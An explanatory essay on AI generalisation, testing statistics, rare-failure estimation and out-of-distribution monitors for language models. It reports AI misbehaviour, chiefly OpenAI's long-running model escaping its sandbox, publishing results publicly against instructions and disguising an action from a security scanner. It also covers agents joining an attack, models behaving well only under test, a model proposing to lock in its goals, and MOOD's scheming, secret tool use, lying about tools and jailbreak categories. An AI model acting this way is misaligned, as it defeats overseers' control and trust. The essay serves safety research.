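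An audience member at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that future systems may search much harder through their options. Two people can agree about every ordinary case and still disagree sharply about which of all possible plans is best. Carlsmith agreed that intense search makes generalisation more worrying, and his essay discusses a closely related problem, the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Suppose a system has to earn as much money as possible but must not lie. It will look for profitable statements that don't count as lies under its own concept of lying. If that concept differs from ours, the most profitable statements may be ones we would call lies. A constraint can therefore fail in the same way as a target when the system strongly pursues a goal that conflicts with it.

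Carlsmith concedes that some useful systems will have long-term goals and so will face this problem. They will also need to give their refusals the right weight. If they give them too little, they will stop refusing when the stakes are high, and if they give them too much, they can become too cautious to be useful. Still, he says nobody has shown that slightly wrong criteria for refusing rogue options would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He seems right about this gap in the case for doom, but the gap is not evidence that such systems will work.

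Carlsmith's comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring than he suggests. He says that classifiers work in alien ways but generalise decently, and that AI motivations might also be alien but generalise decently. Stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues showed that how well classifiers generalise depends heavily on how the new data differ from the training data. Carlsmith also says that the standard must be radically higher for systems that might destroy the world than for image models.

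He also suggests that if some copies of a system misbehave on strange inputs, people could use the many others to help. This works only if the copies fail independently. Copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one may mislead most of them. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack.

### The case that nobody can test

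In an earlier essay, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test a system on safe inputs, where it has no chance to cause a catastrophe, but they want to know how it behaves on dangerous inputs, where it does. If they test it on dangerous inputs and it takes over, nobody can correct the error and try again.

Extrapolating from familiar to unfamiliar behaviour is sometimes reasonable. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the opportunity, although the friend has never had it. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. A system also needs to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, rather than on every conceivable one.

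Extrapolation is harder for powerful AI systems for several reasons. Evaluators may be unable to tell whether a system behaved well on safe inputs, for instance when it took thousands of complicated actions. A system may also deliberately behave well while people are testing it. And fewer inputs are safe as systems become more capable. For example, even interviewing a system is dangerous if it can manipulate people very well.

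Carlsmith recommends changing a system and its situation at different times. Developers would raise its capability while it has no dangerous options, test the finished system at length, and only then give it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know a person well before giving them a dangerous job, and not giving them a mind-altering drug on their first day. The advice is sensible because it shortens the extrapolation. It doesn't help against a system that has been misleading its testers, and Carlsmith says developers must rule this out by other means.

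He is much less optimistic overall than his replies to Yudkowsky and Soares might suggest. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman systems to refuse power if they have strange drives. He thinks this might work, especially for systems of intermediate capability, but that people should try extremely hard not to depend on it.

### People on unfamiliar problems

Every proposal so far relies on people, either to judge the behaviour or to serve as the model of good judgement. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that human moral intuition is unreliable on unfamiliar problems, which he defined in 2014 as those "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" (quoted in *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a set of online lecture notes). He recommends relying less on intuition and more on deliberate reasoning for such problems.

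The notes examine whether philosophers' invented cases are unfamiliar in this sense. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can save them by dropping someone from a footbridge into its path. Few people have been in that position, but most have been betrayed, been used, and had no good option, so perhaps every component of the case is familiar.

According to the notes, a case with familiar components can still be unfamiliar because the combination may introduce something new, as it did for the letter models Zhao and colleagues trained. Cases that look ordinary can also be unfamiliar. Any fast mental process trades accuracy for speed, and in other areas of thought such processes make characteristic errors that expertise doesn't remove.

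One could reply that moral judgement is more like grammar than physics. People's intuitions about how objects move can be false, but all speakers of a language could hardly be wrong about its grammar. On that view there may be no unfamiliar moral problems in Greene's sense. Even so, according to the notes, linguists increasingly distrust expert judgements and prefer controlled experiments, and ethics would need the same care.

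In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the problems that machine-learning systems have with distribution shift and adversarial inputs. He therefore worries that even an aligned AI system could unintentionally corrupt people's values. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human to "a really badly designed AI" that is safe only in the sense of having passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

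A researcher who discussed these ideas with Dai pointed out that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very unlike the one they evolved in, while image classifiers can fail on inputs very close to their training data. The essay about the teddy bears similarly points out that people's extrapolations, though often arbitrary, rarely end in something as absurd as deciding that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do.

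But that record comes mostly from people with limited power, who had time to argue and to reverse their mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how they would judge thousands of strange proposals a day from persuasive systems. The same researcher agreed that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial inputs, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

Familiar values may be defective too. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. If these arguments succeed, extrapolating from what people already approve of could extend mistaken values to unfamiliar situations.

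Reflection doesn't reliably remove such errors, because it starts from the judgements people already have. Two careful people can reach different equilibria, and formal models of the method suggest that this can happen even when they share many starting points. People who have to judge unfamiliar behaviour could allow for this by working separately before comparing answers. Agreement would be modest evidence that the verdict is sound, but if they disagree, the case needs more thought before anyone lets a system act on it.

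### When the model reflects on its own aims

A capable model could do the reflecting itself, and models already weigh ethical considerations to some extent when asked. But reflection can also change what a model aims at. In one scenario, a future assistant thinks for a long time about complicated tasks, and to plan well it often has to consider why it is doing something. For example, it sorts product reviews to judge a product, and it judges the product because a user asked. It might stop there and hand over the results, or it might go on to consider why it does what users ask.

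If it does, it may start to imagine how its goals would apply in situations it has never met, including one where it runs the world. The model's own reasoning then produces a distribution shift, without any unusual input. A model trained to be helpful and harmless could extend patterns in its training to several different conclusions. It could conclude that it wants to be helpful and harmless, that being helpful only means following whatever text came earlier, with no need for humans, or that being harmless requires forcing people to be safe.

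The model might try to make its conclusion permanent. A system with several goals has a reason to decide which matter most and to protect those from later change. This would make the model more reliable if it has understood its goals correctly, but would make any mistake harder to correct. The scenario's author originally hoped that such self-stabilisation would preserve good goals by default, but now thinks this unlikely because a system that wants to make its goals permanent has good reason to reconsider them first.

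A search in September 2025 found no experiments that directly tested how reasoning at length about its own goals affects a model. In an informal session, though, Claude Opus 4.1 spontaneously suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. One conversation is weak evidence, and a model trained to follow instructions may never question them.

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium allows a person's sense of justice to change radically, and it judges the outcome only by whether the person's principles and judgements agree. A model that has reasoned its way to a consistent but harmful aim could pass this test, so its approval of its own behaviour can't replace people's approval. Developers could ask models to reason at length about their goals before release, while the models have no power to act on their answers, and see what they conclude.

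## Finding failure regions before deployment

Developers can also run a system many times before release and count its failures. If they count none, the true failure rate could still be well above zero.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of the situations in the test distribution. It passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

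$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 such tests, the bound is about 0.3%. A system that fails on average once in 400 cases would still pass all 1,000 tests about 8% of the time.

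Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is roughly $4.7/n$. If engineers change the software, they have to restart the mileage count or argue that the change doesn't matter.

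The tests also have to be new to the system. Suppose developers run 1,000 tests, find three failures, repair the system, and rerun the same tests without a failure. They fitted the repair to those tests, so they need 1,000 new tests without a failure before they can claim a failure rate below 0.3%.

### When use differs from testing

The rule of three covers only the distribution $P$ that the tests came from. Suppose we know that no situation is more than $w$ times as common in use as it was in testing. If $Q$ is the distribution in use and $F$ the failure region, then

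$$Q(F)=\sum_{x\in F}Q(x)\;\le\;w\sum_{x\in F}P(x)=w\,P(F)\;\le\;\frac{3w}{n}.$$

For example, a company might test its cars in a dry city where one mile in 500 has heavy rain, then sell them in a city where one mile in ten does. If nothing else differs, $w$ is 50. After 275 million test miles without a death, the bound for the second city is about 55 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for the first. The cars may be safe in the second city, but the test covered only 550,000 miles of heavy rain, too few to rule out a high death rate in such weather. The company would learn much more by doing most of its testing in heavy rain.

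If use includes situations that could never come up in testing, no finite $w$ exists and no bound follows. A car tested only in the desert might fail every time it drives on snow. Engineers who know that such situations make up at most a share $\delta$ of use can count all of them as failures, which gives a bound of $3w/n+\delta$ if $w$ holds for everything else. But they can't learn $\delta$ from the tests. For an AI agent, a situation is a whole task, so tests that each end after an hour can't cover a task that takes three days. Attackers make the problem worse by searching for inputs on which a system fails and using them repeatedly.

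### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests mostly repeat ordinary situations, so engineers can find failures faster by deliberately looking for them. The simplest way is a stress test, in which they choose a variable such as blur, wind speed or document length, increase it in steps, and measure the error at each step. The resulting curve shows where the error exceeds the tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues tested image classifiers in a similar way, as did a study that sorted typhoons by the shape of their paths. Stress tests can't reveal a failure that depends on a variable nobody thought of, and they easily miss failures that occur only when several variables change together.

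A search in a simulator can find such combinations. Engineers supply a simulator, a probability distribution over everything in it that can vary, and a measure of how close each run comes to failure. The search program then looks for the most probable scenario that ends in failure. For example, a simulated car might brake late and misjudge the distance to the car ahead. Suppose these two errors, each measured in standard deviations, are independent and normally distributed, and the car crashes whenever they add up to 6 or more. A stress test that raises each error to 5 while leaving the other at zero finds no crash. The search finds the most probable crash, in which both errors are at 3. This combination is about 8,000 times as probable as one error of 6 with the other at zero. Random simulation would produce one crash in about 90,000 runs on average.

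The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulator does not model glare from a low sun, no search will find a crash caused by glare. The search may also find crashes that could happen only in the simulator. Even a good search can find one failure region and miss another.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a system misbehave. They need access to the system, a description of what counts as misbehaviour, and ideas for what to try. They don't need a simulator or a list of variables, so red-teaming is useful for language models, whose inputs are hard to describe with a few numbers. It produces a collection of inputs that cause failures, but no estimate of how often such inputs occur in use, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add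 in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that automated searches can find failures too rare ever to matter and can miss common ones by searching among the wrong kind of inputs. If a red team finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because its attempts are not random draws from the distribution in use.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a million questions a day and does harm in one answer per million will do harm about once a day. A test with 1,000 questions will almost certainly show no harm, just as it would if the true rate were one in a trillion. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate probabilities far below $1/n$ from $n$ test questions.

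Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would produce a particular next token. They used three small language models and eight simple input distributions, such as random strings of English words. To be able to check the estimates, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs and chose tokens whose measured probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

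Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws samples from a different distribution where the rare event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version does so half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered version then counts as $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$ of an answer. If 250 of 500 tries are harmful, the estimate is $250\times0.0002/500$, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

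The method can give a very inaccurate estimate if the altered distribution rarely produces some of the failures. Suppose the harm comes in two forms, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the altered version produces the first form half the time but the second only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss the second form, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If the second form does appear once, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

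Importance sampling also has to find some failures before it can weigh them, so Wu and Hilton tried a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity instead. It splits each sample of activity into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think such methods are worth developing because searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. For instance, nobody can find an input that makes a good cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, even though the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

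They also suggest a use for such estimates when a model might behave well only in tests. Developers could define a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use. The $w$ in the bound above would then be finite but enormous. Developers would therefore have to show that the failure probability under this distribution is extraordinarily small, which no existing method can do for a large model.

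In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied a method called multilevel splitting to the same test. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one sample in ten gets close to the event, one in ten of those gets closer, and so on for five steps, the event has a probability of one in 100,000. They found that the best method depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. Their method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, which tended to overestimate, but that tendency is useful when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. Errors were still large for individual tokens. Across their tests, the standard deviation of the errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds.

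Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and more realistic failures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asking models the same harmful questions thousands of times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of 313 questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. The researchers then altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, which they used for importance sampling. This let them estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

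They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting the risk for another. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general set of tools for finding and studying rare outputs.

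Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large set is to make a model misbehave, using a smaller sample of prompts. They measured this probability for each prompt in the sample, then looked at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. In their model of this growth, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes misbehavior once in $10^8$ tries and the worst of 1,000 once in $10^4$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is one in $10^2$ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in ten for the worst of 100,000.

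Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. More importantly, they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, so they did not test the forecasts under a distribution shift. They note that real attackers adapt to the model.

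Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. It generates prompts by a fixed random procedure and uses multilevel splitting to estimate the probability that a model writes endlessly or repeats itself. They report estimates from as few as 200 prompts, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates changed substantially with how the prompts were generated, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

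OpenAI's deployment simulation, introduced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), makes the test distribution more realistic by running a new model on conversations like those in real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common 92% of the time. It was less successful at estimating how common they would be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares its estimates with the simple guess that a new model misbehaves as often as the previous one. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the simple guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a developer most needs a warning.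 Like any direct count, it gives little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Failures that appeared in long internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI had built a model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and a limited group of employees was using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only internally. Another time, a security scanner blocked one of its actions, and it disguised what it was doing to avoid detection.

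OpenAI explains in fairly general terms why its tests missed this. It says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss them. It adds that test conditions never perfectly match real use, and that a good test should reflect the kind and length of real tasks. It also notes that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

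OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. These results are encouraging, but the replay used situations that had prompted the fixes, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the model completed in those weeks. Without that number, nobody outside the company can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention.

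### Can developers repair enough failures?

Looking for failures is useful because developers can act on the ones they find. They can retrain the model, as with the CoinRun agent, which was fixed by training on a few levels where the coin had been moved. They can also keep the system out of conditions where it fails. OpenAI reports that when its model improved on the tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use.

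Sceptics object that each repair covers only the last failure and that the list of possible failures is endless. Wu and Hilton note that language models are usually repaired by training them on the inputs a search has found, which generally doesn't protect them well against other search methods. OpenAI's repairs concerned one model in one kind of use, and the Hugging Face break-in of the same month happened in a different kind of use, a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI itself says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

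Even if the list of failures is endless, repairing the most common ones can remove most failures if they become rare quickly enough down the list. Suppose the most common failure occurs in one task per 1,000, the second in one per 4,000, the third in one per 9,000, and the nth in one per 1,000n². Repairing the ten most common then removes 94% of all failures. But if the second occurs in one task per 2,000, the third in one per 3,000, and so on for a million kinds of failure, repairing the first ten removes only 20%.

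Developers can estimate how likely a system is to fail in a way their tests have not yet found. A formula published by I. J. Good in 1953, based on wartime work with Alan Turing, estimates how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If 10,000 tasks reveal 40 kinds of failure and 12 of these occurred in only one task, the chance that the next task shows a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. If that chance stays high after months of repairs, the sceptics are right that new kinds of failure will keep appearing in that system. A low estimate is less conclusive because it holds only while the system is used in the same way. A change in use can make the rarest known failure the most common, and attackers will concentrate on whatever remains unrepaired.

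Engineers can avoid part of this problem by listing the conditions under which they have thoroughly tested a system and allowing it to run only under those conditions. This list, called an operational design domain, also prevents undiscovered failures that occur only under other conditions. It suits a warehouse robot, whose owner controls the floor, the lighting and the shelves. Developers of a general assistant can't write such a list in advance, so they have to rely more on recognising unfamiliar situations during use.

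## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A higher score should mean the input is less like the training data. Engineers usually set the threshold with familiar inputs, because they rarely have a representative collection of unfamiliar ones. For example, a hospital could score 10,000 held-out X-rays from its own archive and set the threshold so that 500 of them exceed it. The false alarm rate on similar X-rays is then about 5%. The detection rate, the share of unfamiliar X-rays that exceed the threshold, depends on what kinds of unfamiliar X-rays turn up.

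Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Ways of scoring an input

The simplest score uses a classifier's confidence. *At the Edge of Understanding* notes in its review of earlier work that the highest class probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, so a detector can raise an alarm when that probability is low. This takes almost no computation, but it misses unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies confidently, as when a network drifts towards calling every unfamiliar scan healthy.

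The energy score uses the class scores $f_k(x)$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so it discards their overall size. Suppose the two class scores are 10 and 6 for one photograph and 3 and $-1$ for another. Both photographs get a top probability of 98%, but their energies are about $-10$ and $-3$. The second photograph counts as less familiar because its energy is higher. Energy suits networks in which unfamiliar inputs produce weak internal signals, a pattern Kang and colleagues observed. It can fail badly on scaled-up inputs like those in Hein and colleagues' theorem, because their rising class scores can make them look extremely familiar.

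Other detectors measure distance in feature space, meaning the space of a network's internal activity. Let $z$ be the activity that an input produces in a late layer, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activity on training examples. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the training mean, relative to how much the training examples vary in that direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 1. An input that differs from the mean by 10 units in the first feature alone has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An input that differs by 5 units in the second alone has a distance of 5, which is very unusual. For a classifier, engineers can compute a separate mean for each class and use the distance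 to the nearest one.

*At the Edge of Understanding* proposes a newer score for language models that uses a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activity as a combination of features. The score adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error to a penalty for rare features. A feature active on a share $p$ of training examples has weight $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples and zero for one active on half of them.

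### Generative models that prefer foreign images

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and can assign a probability density to a new input. Low density seems the most direct evidence that an input is unfamiliar, and Christopher Bishop suggested using it to detect such inputs in 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using a model's density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. The model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. A lower figure means a higher density, so the model assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. The difference of about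 1.07 bits applies to each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, so the density of a typical house-number picture was higher by a factor of about $2^{3300}$.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Stopping training early didn't prevent it. But the effect isn't symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

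A biased coin helps explain how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. It is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet almost every run has about 600 heads, and anyone who saw 1,000 would suspect a different coin. Likewise, in many dimensions, a distribution's point of highest density can be far from anything it normally produces. For a simplified class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the means and variances of the two image collections and the curvature of the model's density. Images that vary little around the average can lie near the density's peak, where real photographs almost never are.

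### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

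Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers the detection rate from 95% to 58%. The detector then raises about 158 alarms per 100,000 inputs, and 37% of them are true. This detector's AUROC is 0.99, so a high AUROC is a poor guide to how useful the alarms will be to the people who check them.

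### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

Detectors are normally trained without unfamiliar inputs, which raises the question of whether any algorithm can be sure to learn the task. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on this question. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

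If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, no algorithm can always learn the best detector from training data, because the two kinds of input may overlap. Suppose a tenth of the films in a hospital's archive show a metal implant, and a detector is trained on that archive. In one case, the unfamiliar films it later meets look nothing like the archive's, so the best detector accepts films with implants. In another, half of all the films it meets are unfamiliar and all of those show an implant, so the best detector rejects every film with an implant, including a few familiar ones. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector that is right for one is wrong for the other, and adding more films from the archive won't help.

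Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find cases where detection is more feasible, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, and that different situations need different ones.

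Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They let the amount of data needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all cases, and several of the negative results then become positive. This relaxation is sensible, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies may not know when they have enough data.

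### Alignment failures missing from the training data

Detection is harder to test on language models because commercial safety classifiers have already learned from examples of most known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on restricted data. Their benchmark, published in May, is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

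They trained guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and flag it if it looks unsafe. The training set had about 85,000 conversations, with prompts from a public dataset and answers that a language model wrote at various levels of harmfulness. Another model judged which conversations were safe. The set left out seven kinds of failure, which the team used as tests:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests
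- lying about tools, for example by announcing success after a function returned an error
- using tools secretly, for example to email a user's data to someone
- writing insecure code
- scheming, where the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan
- extreme flattery
- manipulating users into harming themselves or their own interests

An automated audit found few examples of these failures in the safety training data, and most of the apparent matches were false positives. However, the underlying language models' pretraining data probably described many such failures, so the failures were new only relative to the safety training data.

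The team combined each guard model with OOD detectors trained only on safe conversations. One detector used perplexity, and another used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations. The team multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added it to the guard's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of unsafe conversations like those in training, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations triggered an alarm. In another experiment, they left out the detectors and added the other six kinds of failure to the guard's training data. The table shows what share of each kind of failure the monitors caught when the guards were based on Gemma 2 9B, a public model.

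| Failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors | Guard trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

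The guard alone caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data but less than a third of the new failures on average. The published averages, 38.8% without detectors and 45.7% with them, are higher because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and barely helped with the three types of failure that the guard almost always missed.

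The guard's internal activity may be part of the reason. Conversations like those in training lay mostly along one line in that activity, running from safe to unsafe, and some of the new failures lay along it too. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow task can erase distinctions the task doesn't need, and that a detector that reads this activity can't recover them. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard because all five tended to make the same mistakes.

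Adding detectors sometimes helped more than using a larger model. With both detectors, a guard based on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did about as well as one twenty times its size without them. In the Gemma family, the 27-billion-parameter guard with both detectors did worse than the 9-billion-parameter one. The team suspects it used the wrong training settings for the larger model.

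More varied training data raised the average more than the detectors did. Some of that gain comes from similarities between the failures, such as the two that involve tools. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues compared a single guard trained on six added failures with six guards trained on one each, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six caught it. The single guard did much better on scheming (81.6% compared with 58.4%) and secret tool use (40.7% compared with 23.5%). On the other five failures, the difference was small or favoured the six guards. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. But the conclusion still seems right, because both arrangements caught less than 2% of the insecure code.

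The detectors can also raise false alarms far more than 1% of the time on safe inputs that are unfamiliar. When the team translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. If 2% of a service's 100,000 safe conversations were in a language like this, there would be about 2,950 false alarms instead of 1,000. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili conversations to 7.6%, with no loss on the unsafe tests. This fix needs few examples, but developers have to repeat it for each new kind of harmless input. The benchmark has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the guard alone understood the language or would have let any Swahili conversation through.

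### Treating safety as closeness to ordinary text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trust The Typical* and use no examples of harmful text. Their system, T3, treats any text sufficiently unlike a collection of safe text as a potential threat. The idea is that people can describe ordinary use even though they can't list every future attack.

T3's reference collection has about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three language models convert each prompt into a list of numbers that places it close to prompts with similar meanings. T3 then measures how a new text relates to its neighbours, for example whether it is as close to some reference prompt as that prompt's own near neighbours are. A statistical model fitted to these measurements on safe text turns them into a score. Because T3 compares a text with real safe prompts, it does not mistake the point of highest density for the most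 normal one.

Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and reported the share of safe texts flagged by mistake. On a collection of offensive tweets, T3 flagged 2% of safe texts, compared with 52% for Perspective API, a commercial filter and the best of the competing systems. On a collection of online comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3. Direct attacks and jailbreaks were harder to detect. Across six such tests, the better of T3's two versions flagged between 16% and 81% of safe texts.

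These tests may overstate T3's performance, because the harmful texts came from the benchmarks and the safe ones came from T3's own collection. A detector could do well by recognising the source of a text without detecting harm. This matters most for the claim that T3, trained only on English, works in 14 languages. If the safe texts are English and the harmful ones German, a detector that flags all German text and no English text will get a perfect score. The Swahili result from MOOD shows that this can happen. A test on harmless prompts that sound dangerous is more informative. T3 flagged 22 to 25% of them, compared with 15% for one version of the guard model Llama Guard.

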